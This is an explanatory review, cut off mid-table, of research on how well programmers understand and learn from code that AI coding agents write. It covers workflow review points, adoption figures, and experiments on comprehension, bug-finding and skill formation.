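# Keeping programmers engaged with code that AI agents write: quizzes, critique and annotation

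## From writing code to approving it

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files and runs commands to finish a software task. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor came into wide use during 2025. The programmer describes a change in ordinary language, the agent writes it, and the programmer decides whether to keep it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the repairs that follow agents' contributions, adopts Li and colleagues' description of this as a shift from code that humans write with an agent's help to code that agents write and humans review.

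A review can take an hour of careful reading or a single click. Passive acceptance means approving or keeping generated code without reading it closely enough to explain or correct it. It saves time at first but can leave people in charge of software they do not understand. Some researchers and toolmakers have responded with interfaces that prompt programmers to answer questions about the code, object to it or comment on it. Others doubt that the effort will be worth much once agents make fewer mistakes.

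### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a sports centre's website lets customers book a court but not cancel the booking. A programmer asks an AI agent to let customers cancel online, up to the deadline in the centre's terms. The wording already matters, because the agent will fill in whatever the request leaves open, and this request does not give the deadline.

The agent searches the repository, the store of the project's files and their history, and finds the booking code and a text file with the terms. It picks out "24 hours" from the terms and drafts a plan: add a cancel button, refuse cancellations less than 24 hours before the start, and write tests. Many agents can pause here so that the programmer can read the plan, ask where the 24 hours came from, or strike out a step. A five-line plan is probably the easiest thing to check in the process, but the programmer can also tell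 the agent to skip the pause.

The agent then edits the files, usually showing each edit as a diff, which marks the lines added, removed or altered. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave students an agent that summarised what it had done and proposed each edit as a diff on the student's own code, which the student could accept or reject. A user can go through such diffs line by line or let the software accept them all automatically.

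The agent then runs the tests, small programs that try the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. When a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits again and reruns the test, sometimes for many rounds with nobody watching. A pass is good evidence that the code does what the tests check. But the agent wrote the new tests from the same reading of the terms as the code, so they will pass even if 24 hours is the wrong deadline. The programmer can read the tests, try the button by hand, or accept the pass without checking further.

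Last, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it is merged into the main codebase, from which the centre builds its live website. The pull request contains the full diff, the test results and a description, which the agent has usually written too. The programmer or a colleague can comment on any line, ask for revisions, reject the change or approve it. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that a pull request started by an agent goes through the same review and merge process as any other.

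The programmer can step in at five points: the request, the plan, the edits, the tests and the pull request. The ordinary workflow doesn't check at any of these points whether anyone has read anything.

Earlier tools left the programmer more to do. Autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines at the cursor, but the programmer still chooses which file to open and what to write next. A chatbot answers in text, so the user has to copy the code over, fit it to the existing files, run it and report any error message. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, treats delegation as the difference, because an agent takes on a task of many steps and can inspect files, run commands and make changes on its own. For Balepur and colleagues, the difference is the user's role, which shrinks to prompting and reviewing while the AI writes most of the code. The distinction is not perfectly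 sharp, since people also paste code from chatbots without reading it. Still, fitting a snippet into a program requires some contact with both the snippet and the program, and an agent removes that step.

### How much code agents write

More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, began as an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents started 110 million pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which takes its figures from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). The true share may be higher, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. Rojas notes that the percentage is a share of pull requests, not lines of code. About 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest, so the reviewer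 often has more to look through.

Other estimates vary widely because they measure different things. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request, and attributed 6.7% of non-bot activity in the projects it followed to AI in March 2026, up from 1.6% in December. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. In a survey by the company Sonar, 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) presents the Google and Sonar figures together and concludes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Google may stop reporting its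 percentage. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported in October that Pichai no longer considers it relevant and that the company now tracks productivity and quality.

The tasks have grown longer as well. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A 27-hour task would take a human expert more than three working days,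 though the agent may finish much sooner. The agent should still fail half the time on tasks of that length, so somebody has to check which results are good.

People do give agents work of this size. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. They also found that more than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers using agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

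Reviewers have to check all this output. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million recorded work events to compare 718 firms before and after they adopted AI tools, which they did at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but not all of that gain reached the firms' software output, because review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. This is some evidence that reviewers aren't all simply clicking approve, but it doesn't show how closely they read, since a review can also take longer because the change waits in a queue.

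### Four problems that are easy to confuse

People who worry about programmers no longer writing code tend to conflate four issues: comprehension, skill formation, skill erosion and over-reliance. The cancel button example can show how they differ. Suppose for now that the centre's terms set 24 hours for everybody, so the agent's code is correct.

Comprehension is a person's ability to say what a particular piece of code does and why, and to find faults in it or extend it. A programmer who has worked with dates and times for years, and wrote such code by hand just last week, approves the pull request between two meetings. On Friday a colleague asks where the site enforces the deadline, and she doesn't know. She lacks comprehension of this program, even though her skills are intact, the change contained nothing new for her to learn, and the code she approved was correct.

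Skill formation means gaining an ability that carries over to new code, such as learning to use a library (a package of ready-made functions). Suppose a trainee spends an hour on the same diff and can then explain every line. A month later, another project needs code for a deadline, and he cannot write it because he learned to follow the calls to the date library but not to choose them himself. Balepur and colleagues distinguish research on learning, which tests for general skills, from their own study, which tests whether people can reason about and work with the code they have just made.

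Skill erosion is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For example, a programmer who wrote one kind of code for a decade might have left it to agents since 2025. He still reads diffs quickly and explains them well, but when the agent is unavailable for a day, a job that used to take him twenty minutes takes the afternoon.

Over-reliance is accepting an AI system's output where it is wrong or where the person needed to judge it. Suppose the terms in the example also contain a clause that sets a 48-hour deadline for group bookings, and the agent missed it. A programmer reads the whole diff, understands it, and could have written it unaided. But the agent wrote in its description that the deadline follows the terms, and she does not open them to check, so the mistake goes live.

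*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes cognitive offloading, where a person hands a discrete job such as spell-checking to a tool, from what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, where a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Letting the agent write the date arithmetic was offloading, which is not a fault in itself, but letting it decide what the centre had promised its customers was closer to surrender.

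In practice, the four problems overlap, and one often leads to another. Somebody who cannot follow a diff, for example, will have trouble seeing that it is wrong. But an experiment that measures one of the problems does not measure the others. A quiz on a program that a student finished ten minutes ago does not measure how a year of using agents affects a professional.

### Naur's theory and Bainbridge's ironies

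Concern about whether programmers understand their code predates AI-written code. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) held that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads. He called this knowledge a theory. Programmers who have it understand how the program handles the problem at hand, and can explain why each part is as it is and see how a new demand would fit in. In one of his cases, a second team set out to extend a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the machine. The team had full documentation and advice from the original team, but several of its proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches instead. The original team saw the trouble at once. Naur considered a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing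 useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive the program, a new team has to rebuild the theory.

Storey applies the argument to generative AI. Developers who write code from scratch, even messy code, build at least a partial mental model of it, but those who accept generated code may not. Storey calls the gaps that build up across a team cognitive debt. However, Naur reasoned from a few cases, and in 1985 nobody could give a machine a program's text and ask it to propose a modification. We therefore can't tell from his paper how far an agent that reads the whole repository can substitute for the missing theory.

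Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Their manual skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator may be out of practice after years of monitoring, when a fault is likely to require more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. A programmer who approves agents' work all year and then has to find out, at night, why the booking site is losing payments is in much the same position. The comparison is weaker for everyday review because a pull request, unlike a fault in a chemical reactor,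 can wait until morning.

### Quiz, critique and annotation

Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. Interfaces for coding agents can include activities that take less effort. Designers call such an activity a cognitive forcing function when it makes a person think before they can see, accept or use the AI system's answer. The same activities can also be voluntary.

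In a quiz, the programmer answers questions about the code and has the answers checked. A question about the cancel button might be what happens when a customer tries to cancel 23 hours before the start. In a critique, the programmer looks for problems with the change, such as a booking it would handle wrongly. In annotation, the programmer attaches comments to specific lines of a plan or diff, such as "not for groups" beside the 24-hour limit, and the agent can then act on them.

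The activities differ in which of the four problems they can address. If the software generates its quiz from the diff, the correct answers also come from the diff, so the programmer who never opened the terms would get full marks. Group customers would still see the wrong deadline. A request for a critique at least gives the programmer a reason to look outside the code, if she takes it seriously.

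## How well people understand code an AI wrote for them

Researchers who study how programmers understand code have nearly always tested them on code that someone else wrote. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) reviewed a survey of 95 such experiments and found none that tested people on code they had produced themselves. There seemed little need for such tests when people wrote their own programs. Some teachers are an exception, because they quiz students about the programs they hand in.

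Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (2026) that once an AI writes the code, a finished task is evidence about the AI as much as about the person. Researchers therefore test the person separately. They can ask people to recognise their own code, say what a part of it is for, predict what a change would do, sketch how the parts connect, find a planted bug, or extend the program. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) scores people's explanations separately for how well they understand the solution and the process that led to it. Scalabrino, Oliveto and colleagues are interested in whether developers can argue for their implementation choices.

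A programmer might do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In the cancel button example, she might be able to explain from the diff that the code compares two times but not know why the agent put the check on the server rather than in the web page.

### A game built by prompting or by typing

The clearest evidence that people understand less when an agent writes the code comes from Balepur and colleagues, who randomly assigned 54 computer science students at two US colleges to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe, with one of two AI tools. Half used Aider, an open-source agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot on the same model that could not see their files and gave at most five lines of generic code per reply, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. The experiment therefore compares delegating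 code to an agent with writing it with a chatbot's help. Balepur and colleagues did not include a group without AI because participants in such groups often use it anyway.

The students had 50 minutes and did not know that a test would follow. After handing in the game, each of them answered 12 questions about their own code, which they could no longer see apart from snippets in the questions. A newer model, GPT-5.2, fitted the questions to each student's files. One question, for example, picked out the line of text that shows whose turn it is, and asked what would happen if its identifier changed in the page but not in the game logic. (The text would never update.)

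The agent group produced a more accurate game in less time. On the questions it did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations overall, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. The size of the gap depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question (three of each) | Agent group | Chatbot group | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the names that occur in your code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
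| Pick your own snippet from two that do the same thing | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a piece of your code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict what a change to it would do | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Averaged over the four types, the agent group got about 67% right and the chatbot group about 84%.

Because a model wrote new questions for each person, the questions could easily have been wrong, guessable or harder for one group than the other. Balepur and colleagues checked for all three problems. Two students who tried a dozen of the recall questions without seeing the code got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not reveal the answers. In checks of the recall questions used in the experiment, between 94% and 100% were accurate, with similar rates in both groups. The researchers also read 40 of the reasoning questions and found the marked answer correct in every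 one. They compared a few of the groups' questions side by side and saw no difference in difficulty, although this is a weaker check.

The largest gap was in recognising one's own code, which matters least in practice. Somebody who typed a loop an hour ago will recognise it, while the agent group did little better than guessing. But programmers rarely need to know which of two equivalent versions is theirs. Predicting the effect of a change is much closer to a maintainer's work, and the groups scored about the same on that. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The first explanation is not very convincing, since both groups got a quarter of those questions wrong. The gap in understanding the code's purpose is harder to dismiss, because students with the agent could not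 identify what a central piece of their own program was for more than a third of the time.

Another possible explanation is that the agent group had more code to remember. Its JavaScript files, which hold the game logic, averaged 125 lines against 83 for the chatbot group, partly because the agent group had finished more of the game. Within the agent group, students whose files were shorter and had fewer comments also understood them better. But comprehension was still significantly lower in the agent group in a regression that controlled for how much of the game each student had completed. Adding completion to the regression raised the share of variation in comprehension that it explained only from 40% to 42%.

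Prior skill was a much better predictor of comprehension. The students had taken a short quiz on web programming before the task, and in both groups those with higher scores tended to understand the code better. In the chatbot group, they also built better games, while in the agent group nearly everyone's game was good. An instructor or manager who looked only at the agent group's finished games would therefore have had trouble telling the experts from the novices.

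### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a win for occupying all four corners, a colour for each player's symbols, and a reset button. Everybody used the limited chatbot this time, so students from the agent group could no longer delegate writing the code. The agent group did about as well as the others.

Balepur and colleagues think that two effects cancelled out. They fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions that splits an overall effect into routes. They estimate that having used the agent raised students' accuracy on the extension by about 18 percentage points because they started from a better game, and lowered it by about 20 points because they understood the game less. The overall effect, including a small part that neither route explains, was a gain of 4 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss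 of 16 to a gain of 24, so the true effect could be a useful benefit or a serious harm.

The evidence for the split is also weaker than the evidence for the gap in comprehension. The researchers assigned the tool at random, but they could not assign comprehension, and students who understood their code better may have been better at extending code for other reasons. The quiz on web programming controls for some of that but probably not all. The test matters most for people who will at some point have to work without an agent, since a programmer who still has one would normally ask it to add the reset button.

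### Looking for planted bugs

Oertel and colleagues asked 35 students, academic staff and professional developers to find bugs in code, a job that people still have when an agent is available. Each participant first received three small Java tasks, such as turning a percentage into a grade. They solved one by hand, solved another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of the third. Every solution had to pass the researchers' tests. The experimenter then planted four bugs in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by swapping a plus for a minus, and asked the participant to find them without running the code.

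The participants had not known about this beforehand. They also learned whether they could use the model only after reading a task's description, so that knowing this would not make them read less carefully. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and in what order.

| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
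| Time per bug found, as modelled | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

After adjustment for differences between tasks, participants and the order of work, people were 22% faster on code they had written than on code they had generated. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be very small. The difference between generated and unseen code is much more certain. People evidently learn something about code by prompting for it and fitting it into a file, although participants did more of that work than an agent's user would. The researchers ran the language model, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, on their own hardware with its reasoning mode off, and participants used it as a chatbot rather than an agent. It failed the grading task in all ten attempts when the researchers gave it only the task description.

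Part of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original line for 59% of the bugs they found in their own code, compared with 34% in generated code. Five of them thought that making mistakes while writing had helped, because they then knew where to look. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have measured recall as much as comprehension. If so, the advantage might shrink over months as people forget what they wrote. The experiment didn't test this, because participants searched for bugs shortly after writing the code.

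Participants took 14 minutes 31 seconds on average to produce a working solution with the model, and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. Using the model saved them about ten minutes of writing but added half a minute to the time they needed to look for the bugs.

But the tasks were too small for poor comprehension to waste much time. Each program was a single method, and even people who had never seen it needed only about four minutes to go through it. Someone who has lost track of a system with hundreds of files may need days to understand it again. The half-minute also leaves out the bugs that people missed. With four bugs in each program, the difference between 88.5% and 80% is roughly one extra missed bug for every three people, and one bug on a live website can easily take up ten minutes. Finally, participants searched each program only once, whereas a team may read the same code many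 times.

People did not use the time they saved to check more carefully. In the screen recordings, Oertel and colleagues found about as much testing, debugging and rereading with the model as without it. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially; one described it as "tests pass, zap, done".

Participants had some sense of how well they understood the code. Before searching for bugs, 12 of 33 rated their understanding of their self-written code higher than that of their generated code, 18 rated the two the same, and three rated their understanding of the generated code higher. Higher ratings were associated with faster bug-finding. Similarly, among Balepur and colleagues' students, those who said they understood their code tended to score better, and agent users reported weaker understanding even though they preferred the agent. This is mildly encouraging,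 because people who know they don't understand their code can at least decide to read it.

### Changes to an existing codebase

Much professional programming is changing programs that other people wrote, and the evidence that AI reduces understanding is weaker for this kind of work. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two features to a sports-analytics web application of 3,818 lines, one without AI and one with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor. The paper does not name the model Copilot used. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher.

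Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started the second feature. That should have raised their second score, but it didn't. Copilot may have kept the score from rising, or participants may have been tired, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which. The results do show that passing tests was a poor guide to comprehension. One participant passed all 13 tests by pasting in the first solution Copilot offered, then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

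Alakmeh and colleagues avoided order effects by randomly assigning 21 students to two groups. One group could use the free version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and the other could use only ordinary web searches and documentation. Both groups had to add user registration to a shopping website with more than 200 files, which required changing at least five. Afterwards, they sketched how the relevant parts of the system connected and answered multiple-choice questions about the code. The average score was 0.59 out of 1 with AI and 0.62 without.

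These results don't necessarily contradict the larger gap in the tic-tac-toe experiment. Alakmeh and colleagues' comparison included so few people, with such varied scores, that it is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, enough to hide a gap of that size. The students also used a chatbot rather than an agent, which kept them in closer contact with the code. The comparison groups didn't understand the code especially well either, and fewer than half of those without AI finished the registration task. People may still not understand a large, unfamiliar system clearly after working on it for two hours, so they may have less understanding to lose by using AI.

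Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide large differences between participants. They used screen recordings, chat logs, questionnaires and the sketches to sort participants into three types. The eight "AI-steered" participants, who tended to let the AI plan the work or to be lost without it, averaged 0.36 on comprehension. The ten "understanding-gated" participants, who formed their own picture of the system and planned the change but relied on AI to carry it out, averaged 0.76. The three "self-sufficient" participants averaged 0.73.

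The large contrast between the groups partly reflects how the researchers formed them. They classified participants by the quality of their sketches, which also counted toward the comprehension score. Three of the eight AI-steered participants had no access to AI during the task, so using it then cannot have caused their low scores. A second task, in which everyone had to build a login function without outside help, is more informative. Four of the five AI-steered participants who had ChatGPT finished the registration task, but none of them completed the login function, which had a similar structure. Only the three self-sufficient participants completed it.

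### What people read and what they skip

If people differ this much with the same tool, how they use it may matter as much as whether they use it. Balepur and colleagues recorded how students in the agent group handled each proposed edit and compared comprehension scores by habit. Each row includes every student who used that habit at least once, so a student can appear in more than one row.

| How the student handled edits | Mean comprehension | Mean score on the earlier quiz | Students |
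|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 0.615 | 0.603 | 6 |
| Rejected the edits or changed them by hand | 0.661 | 0.682 | 15 |
| Accepted all edits with one click | 0.664 | 0.669 | 20 |
| Accepted edits file by file | 0.777 | 0.714 | 7 |

Accepting edits one file at a time may improve comprehension, but only seven students did so, and they knew more about web programming to begin with. The association had the same direction in a regression that controlled for quiz scores, though Balepur and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Even these students scored below the chatbot group's average of about 0.84. So if careful review helps, it did not make up for not having written the code, at least with an interface that required only a click.

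Students who at some point told the agent what to do in terms of code averaged 0.743, while those who pasted in the task's criteria averaged 0.654, although the two groups had almost the same quiz scores. Nearly four in five prompts were pasted criteria, and Balepur and colleagues propose that agents discourage this kind of prompt. Asking for an explanation was not enough on its own, since the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 0.635.

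Qiao and colleagues split their 15 participants by comprehension score and watched the recordings. On average, the higher-scoring half went back to look at the code 10.8 times after writing or inserting some of it, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The lower-scoring half spent 24% of the session reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring half, so time spent looking at an AI's output is a bad measure of engagement with it. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who kept more of the model's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts were slower to find bugs later.

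These are all correlations, and they could arise because people who already understand code well find it easier to check, know what to look for and can phrase requests in technical terms. To find out whether checking produces understanding, researchers would need to make some people check the code and leave others alone.

Professionals also vary in how carefully they read generated code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, who used tools such as ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it, while 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. Nearly all (93%) agreed that an AI had at some point solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand. Those who read more carefully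 reported fewer bugs in code they had accepted (a rank correlation of −0.53), but both answers were self-reported, and conscientious people may simply describe themselves favourably. About half of those with eight or more years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with around one in ten of the rest.

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small web application with tools of their choice. Midway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it. Developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Two more had typed very little but were just as quick. Their teams had written instruction files that made the agent follow the team's usual structure, so the new code was laid out like code they already knew. Another developer had deliberately read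 the name of every function the AI generated, and that worked too.

Familiar structure is a promising way to help programmers understand code because it requires no extra effort from them during review. It probably helps them find their way around more than it helps them notice a wrong rule inside a familiar function. Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on authorship, reading or shared conventions, not on seniority. Fourteen sessions are not quite enough to rule out seniority, since the three developers who could not find the code were all juniors.

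People's attention also changes during a single task. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers at a company in the Philippines, with under one to more than ten years of experience. Each used the coding agent Cline (the paper does not name the model) to write a script that copies data between Excel files. They were engaged during planning. Three checked the files in the folder before they started, and three read the conversation and the plan closely. Once Cline began to write and run code, a lot of text scrolled past, and two of them looked away from the screen. The paper's title is one participant's comment on the output. At the end, they mostly checked whether the new Excel file was right and paid little attention to the script.

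Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two felt able to summarise the first function. The number of functions matters little, and four people doing one short task, with nobody doing it by hand for comparison, can't show how engineers in general behave. Still, their behaviour was sensible given what they could see. Opening the spreadsheet was the easiest way to check the work, and the one participant who noticed a problem in it corrected the agent until the result was right. Missing columns are easy to see in a spreadsheet, but a booking site that gives groups the wrong cancellation deadline looks fine until a group tries to cancel.

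## What people learn when AI helps with an unfamiliar task

Someone who has an agent build a tic-tac-toe game may never touch the game again but may well need the library it used. To measure whether people gain skills, researchers have to give them something new to learn and then test them on code they have not seen.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied what working programmers learn when AI helps them with an unfamiliar task. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and had little to gain from an unfavourable result.

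### Thirty-five minutes with Trio

Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while waiting for something, such as a reply from a server. It is less well known than asyncio, Python's built-in library, and has some concepts of its own. In the first of two tasks, participants wrote a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. This requires a "nursery", Trio's name for a block of code that starts several functions and ends only when all have finished. In the second task, they wrote a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Both tasks came with starter code, a short explanation of the concepts and some examples.

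Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people through a crowd-work platform and paid each a flat $150. Most were professional or freelance programmers, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. All used Python at least weekly, but none had used the Trio library. After a warm-up exercise without AI, they had up to 35 minutes for both tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution to either task on request.

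Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, worth 27 points, on seven concepts from the tasks. Some questions were about principles, such as what happens to a parent task when a child task fails with an unhandled error. Others involved reading or debugging code. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query. The quiz therefore measured roughly what a reviewer of generated code needs to know.

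Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping their comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second pilot, despite stricter warnings. The same problem led Balepur and colleagues to do without such a group. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings, and found no further cheating. In a later pilot with 20 people, only 60% of those without AI finished in time, because several got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, such as how to format a string. The researchers added hints on that syntax for the main trial.

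### A gap of 17 percentage points

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to figures Anthropic published alongside the paper. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Its size is uncertain because each group had only 26 people, and the published figures imply a 95% interval of very roughly 4 to 30 percentage points. People who used the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39), but all of them completed the second task and four people without AI did not.

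The gap was 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower than the other group's. Later accounts often get this wrong. *Agents That Teach* (2026), for example, reports that the AI users "scored 17% lower", but a score 17% below the other group's 67% would be about 56%. The confusion starts with Shen and Tamkin, who write of a 17% reduction. They also put the difference at 4.15 of the 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points, and do not explain the discrepancy.

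The gap was widest on debugging and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but their recordings suggest an explanation. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median participant with AI ran into one. Many errors were only typos, but fixing others required some understanding of Trio. For instance, Trio raises an error if a programmer passes it the result of calling a function instead of the function itself, and the quiz covered that kind of mistake. People who had to fix such errors themselves had already practised for the debugging questions.

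### Six ways of using the assistant

Results in the AI group varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the group into six patterns by what people asked, how often they asked, and how long they spent coding. The patterns cover 24 people, although they had 25 recordings.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
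| Delegation | Asked only for code and used it as the answer | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Had the AI check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
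| Generation, then comprehension | Asked for code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged about 33%.

Delegation and generation followed by questions look almost the same on a recording, because in both the assistant writes the code and the person puts it into the file. The two people who then asked the assistant about the code scored 86%, while the delegators scored 39%. Those two took four and a half minutes longer than the delegators. If the questions caused the difference in scores, spending a few minutes on them would help people learn much more about a library, and an interface that prompted people to ask would be worth having.

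But the participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask follow-up questions may be more curious than others, or may know enough about asynchronous programming to see which questions are useful, and they would probably have scored well anyway. Also, the four people who kept asking the assistant to debug may have done so because they were already lost, which would explain why they took 31 minutes and scored 24%.

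The groups are also tiny, and individual scores had a standard deviation of around 22 points, so the average of two people can easily be 15 points too high or too low by chance. And 86% was the highest of six averages that Shen and Tamkin calculated after the trial, so it is more likely to be too high than too low.

Experiments that assign people to a way of using AI would give better evidence. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that in these experiments, researchers can randomise the interface or feedback people get, but not how hard they think. Researchers also seldom observe the thinking well enough to be sure that it produced the result.

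Still, such experiments give some support to the idea that making people use AI differently can help them learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identified six that gave learners the same AI tool and steered a randomly chosen group towards using it as a tutor, in subjects from mathematics to programming. In four of them, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. It did not in the other two, one of which used a tutor that gave only hints. The other used written guidance, which led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam results.

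### Objections to the trial

The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, rejects the trial's main conclusion, arguing that the two groups did not have comparable tools. Participants wrote their code on a website for job interviews that apparently lacked code completion and other ordinary aids. The assistant made up for the missing aids in only one group, so on this view the trial compared having tools with not having them.

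The objection is convincing for the time results. In the last pilot, before the syntax hints were added, the AI group was 1.11 standard deviations faster than the group without AI, and most of that advantage was gone in the main trial. The objection is less convincing for the quiz results, because trouble with syntax should have left people less time to learn Trio, yet the group without AI knew more about it at the end. However, an ordinary editor might have prevented some of the errors that people learned from, so the loss compared with programmers who have their usual tools could be smaller than 17 points.

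Both groups also worked under time pressure and for a flat fee, with no reason to care about Trio after the session. One AI user said afterwards that they "got lazy" and had not read the introduction to the library closely. Another had wanted to understand Trio better but did not expect to have the time. Programmers face deadlines at work too, but they have more reason to learn a library if they will depend on it for years.

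In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objects to the time comparison for another reason: about half of the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code instead of pasting it. Without the retypers, the AI users were 25% faster. Retyping did not help them learn, since they scored about the same as those who pasted. Goedecke also wonders why the researchers used GPT-4o, which was already dated at the time and is far behind the models in use in December 2026. The choice of model probably matters less for the quiz result than it seems, because GPT-4o could already solve both tasks outright. A newer model might explain Trio better, but people would have no more to work out for themselves.

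A more serious limit is that the trial was short. People spent at most 35 minutes with the library and took the quiz right afterwards, whereas programmers usually learn a library over weeks of use. As jenniferplusplus notes, teachers would normally test again later.

### Experiments that found a loss, no change or a gain

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) randomly assigned first-year students in Australia to complete three short C programming tasks with either ChatGPT (GPT-4.5) or Google with its AI features switched off. The analysis included 55 of the 59 students. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for the Google group. Both groups then answered ten open questions without seeing their code, first immediately and again 48 hours later.

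| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Questions, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Questions, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

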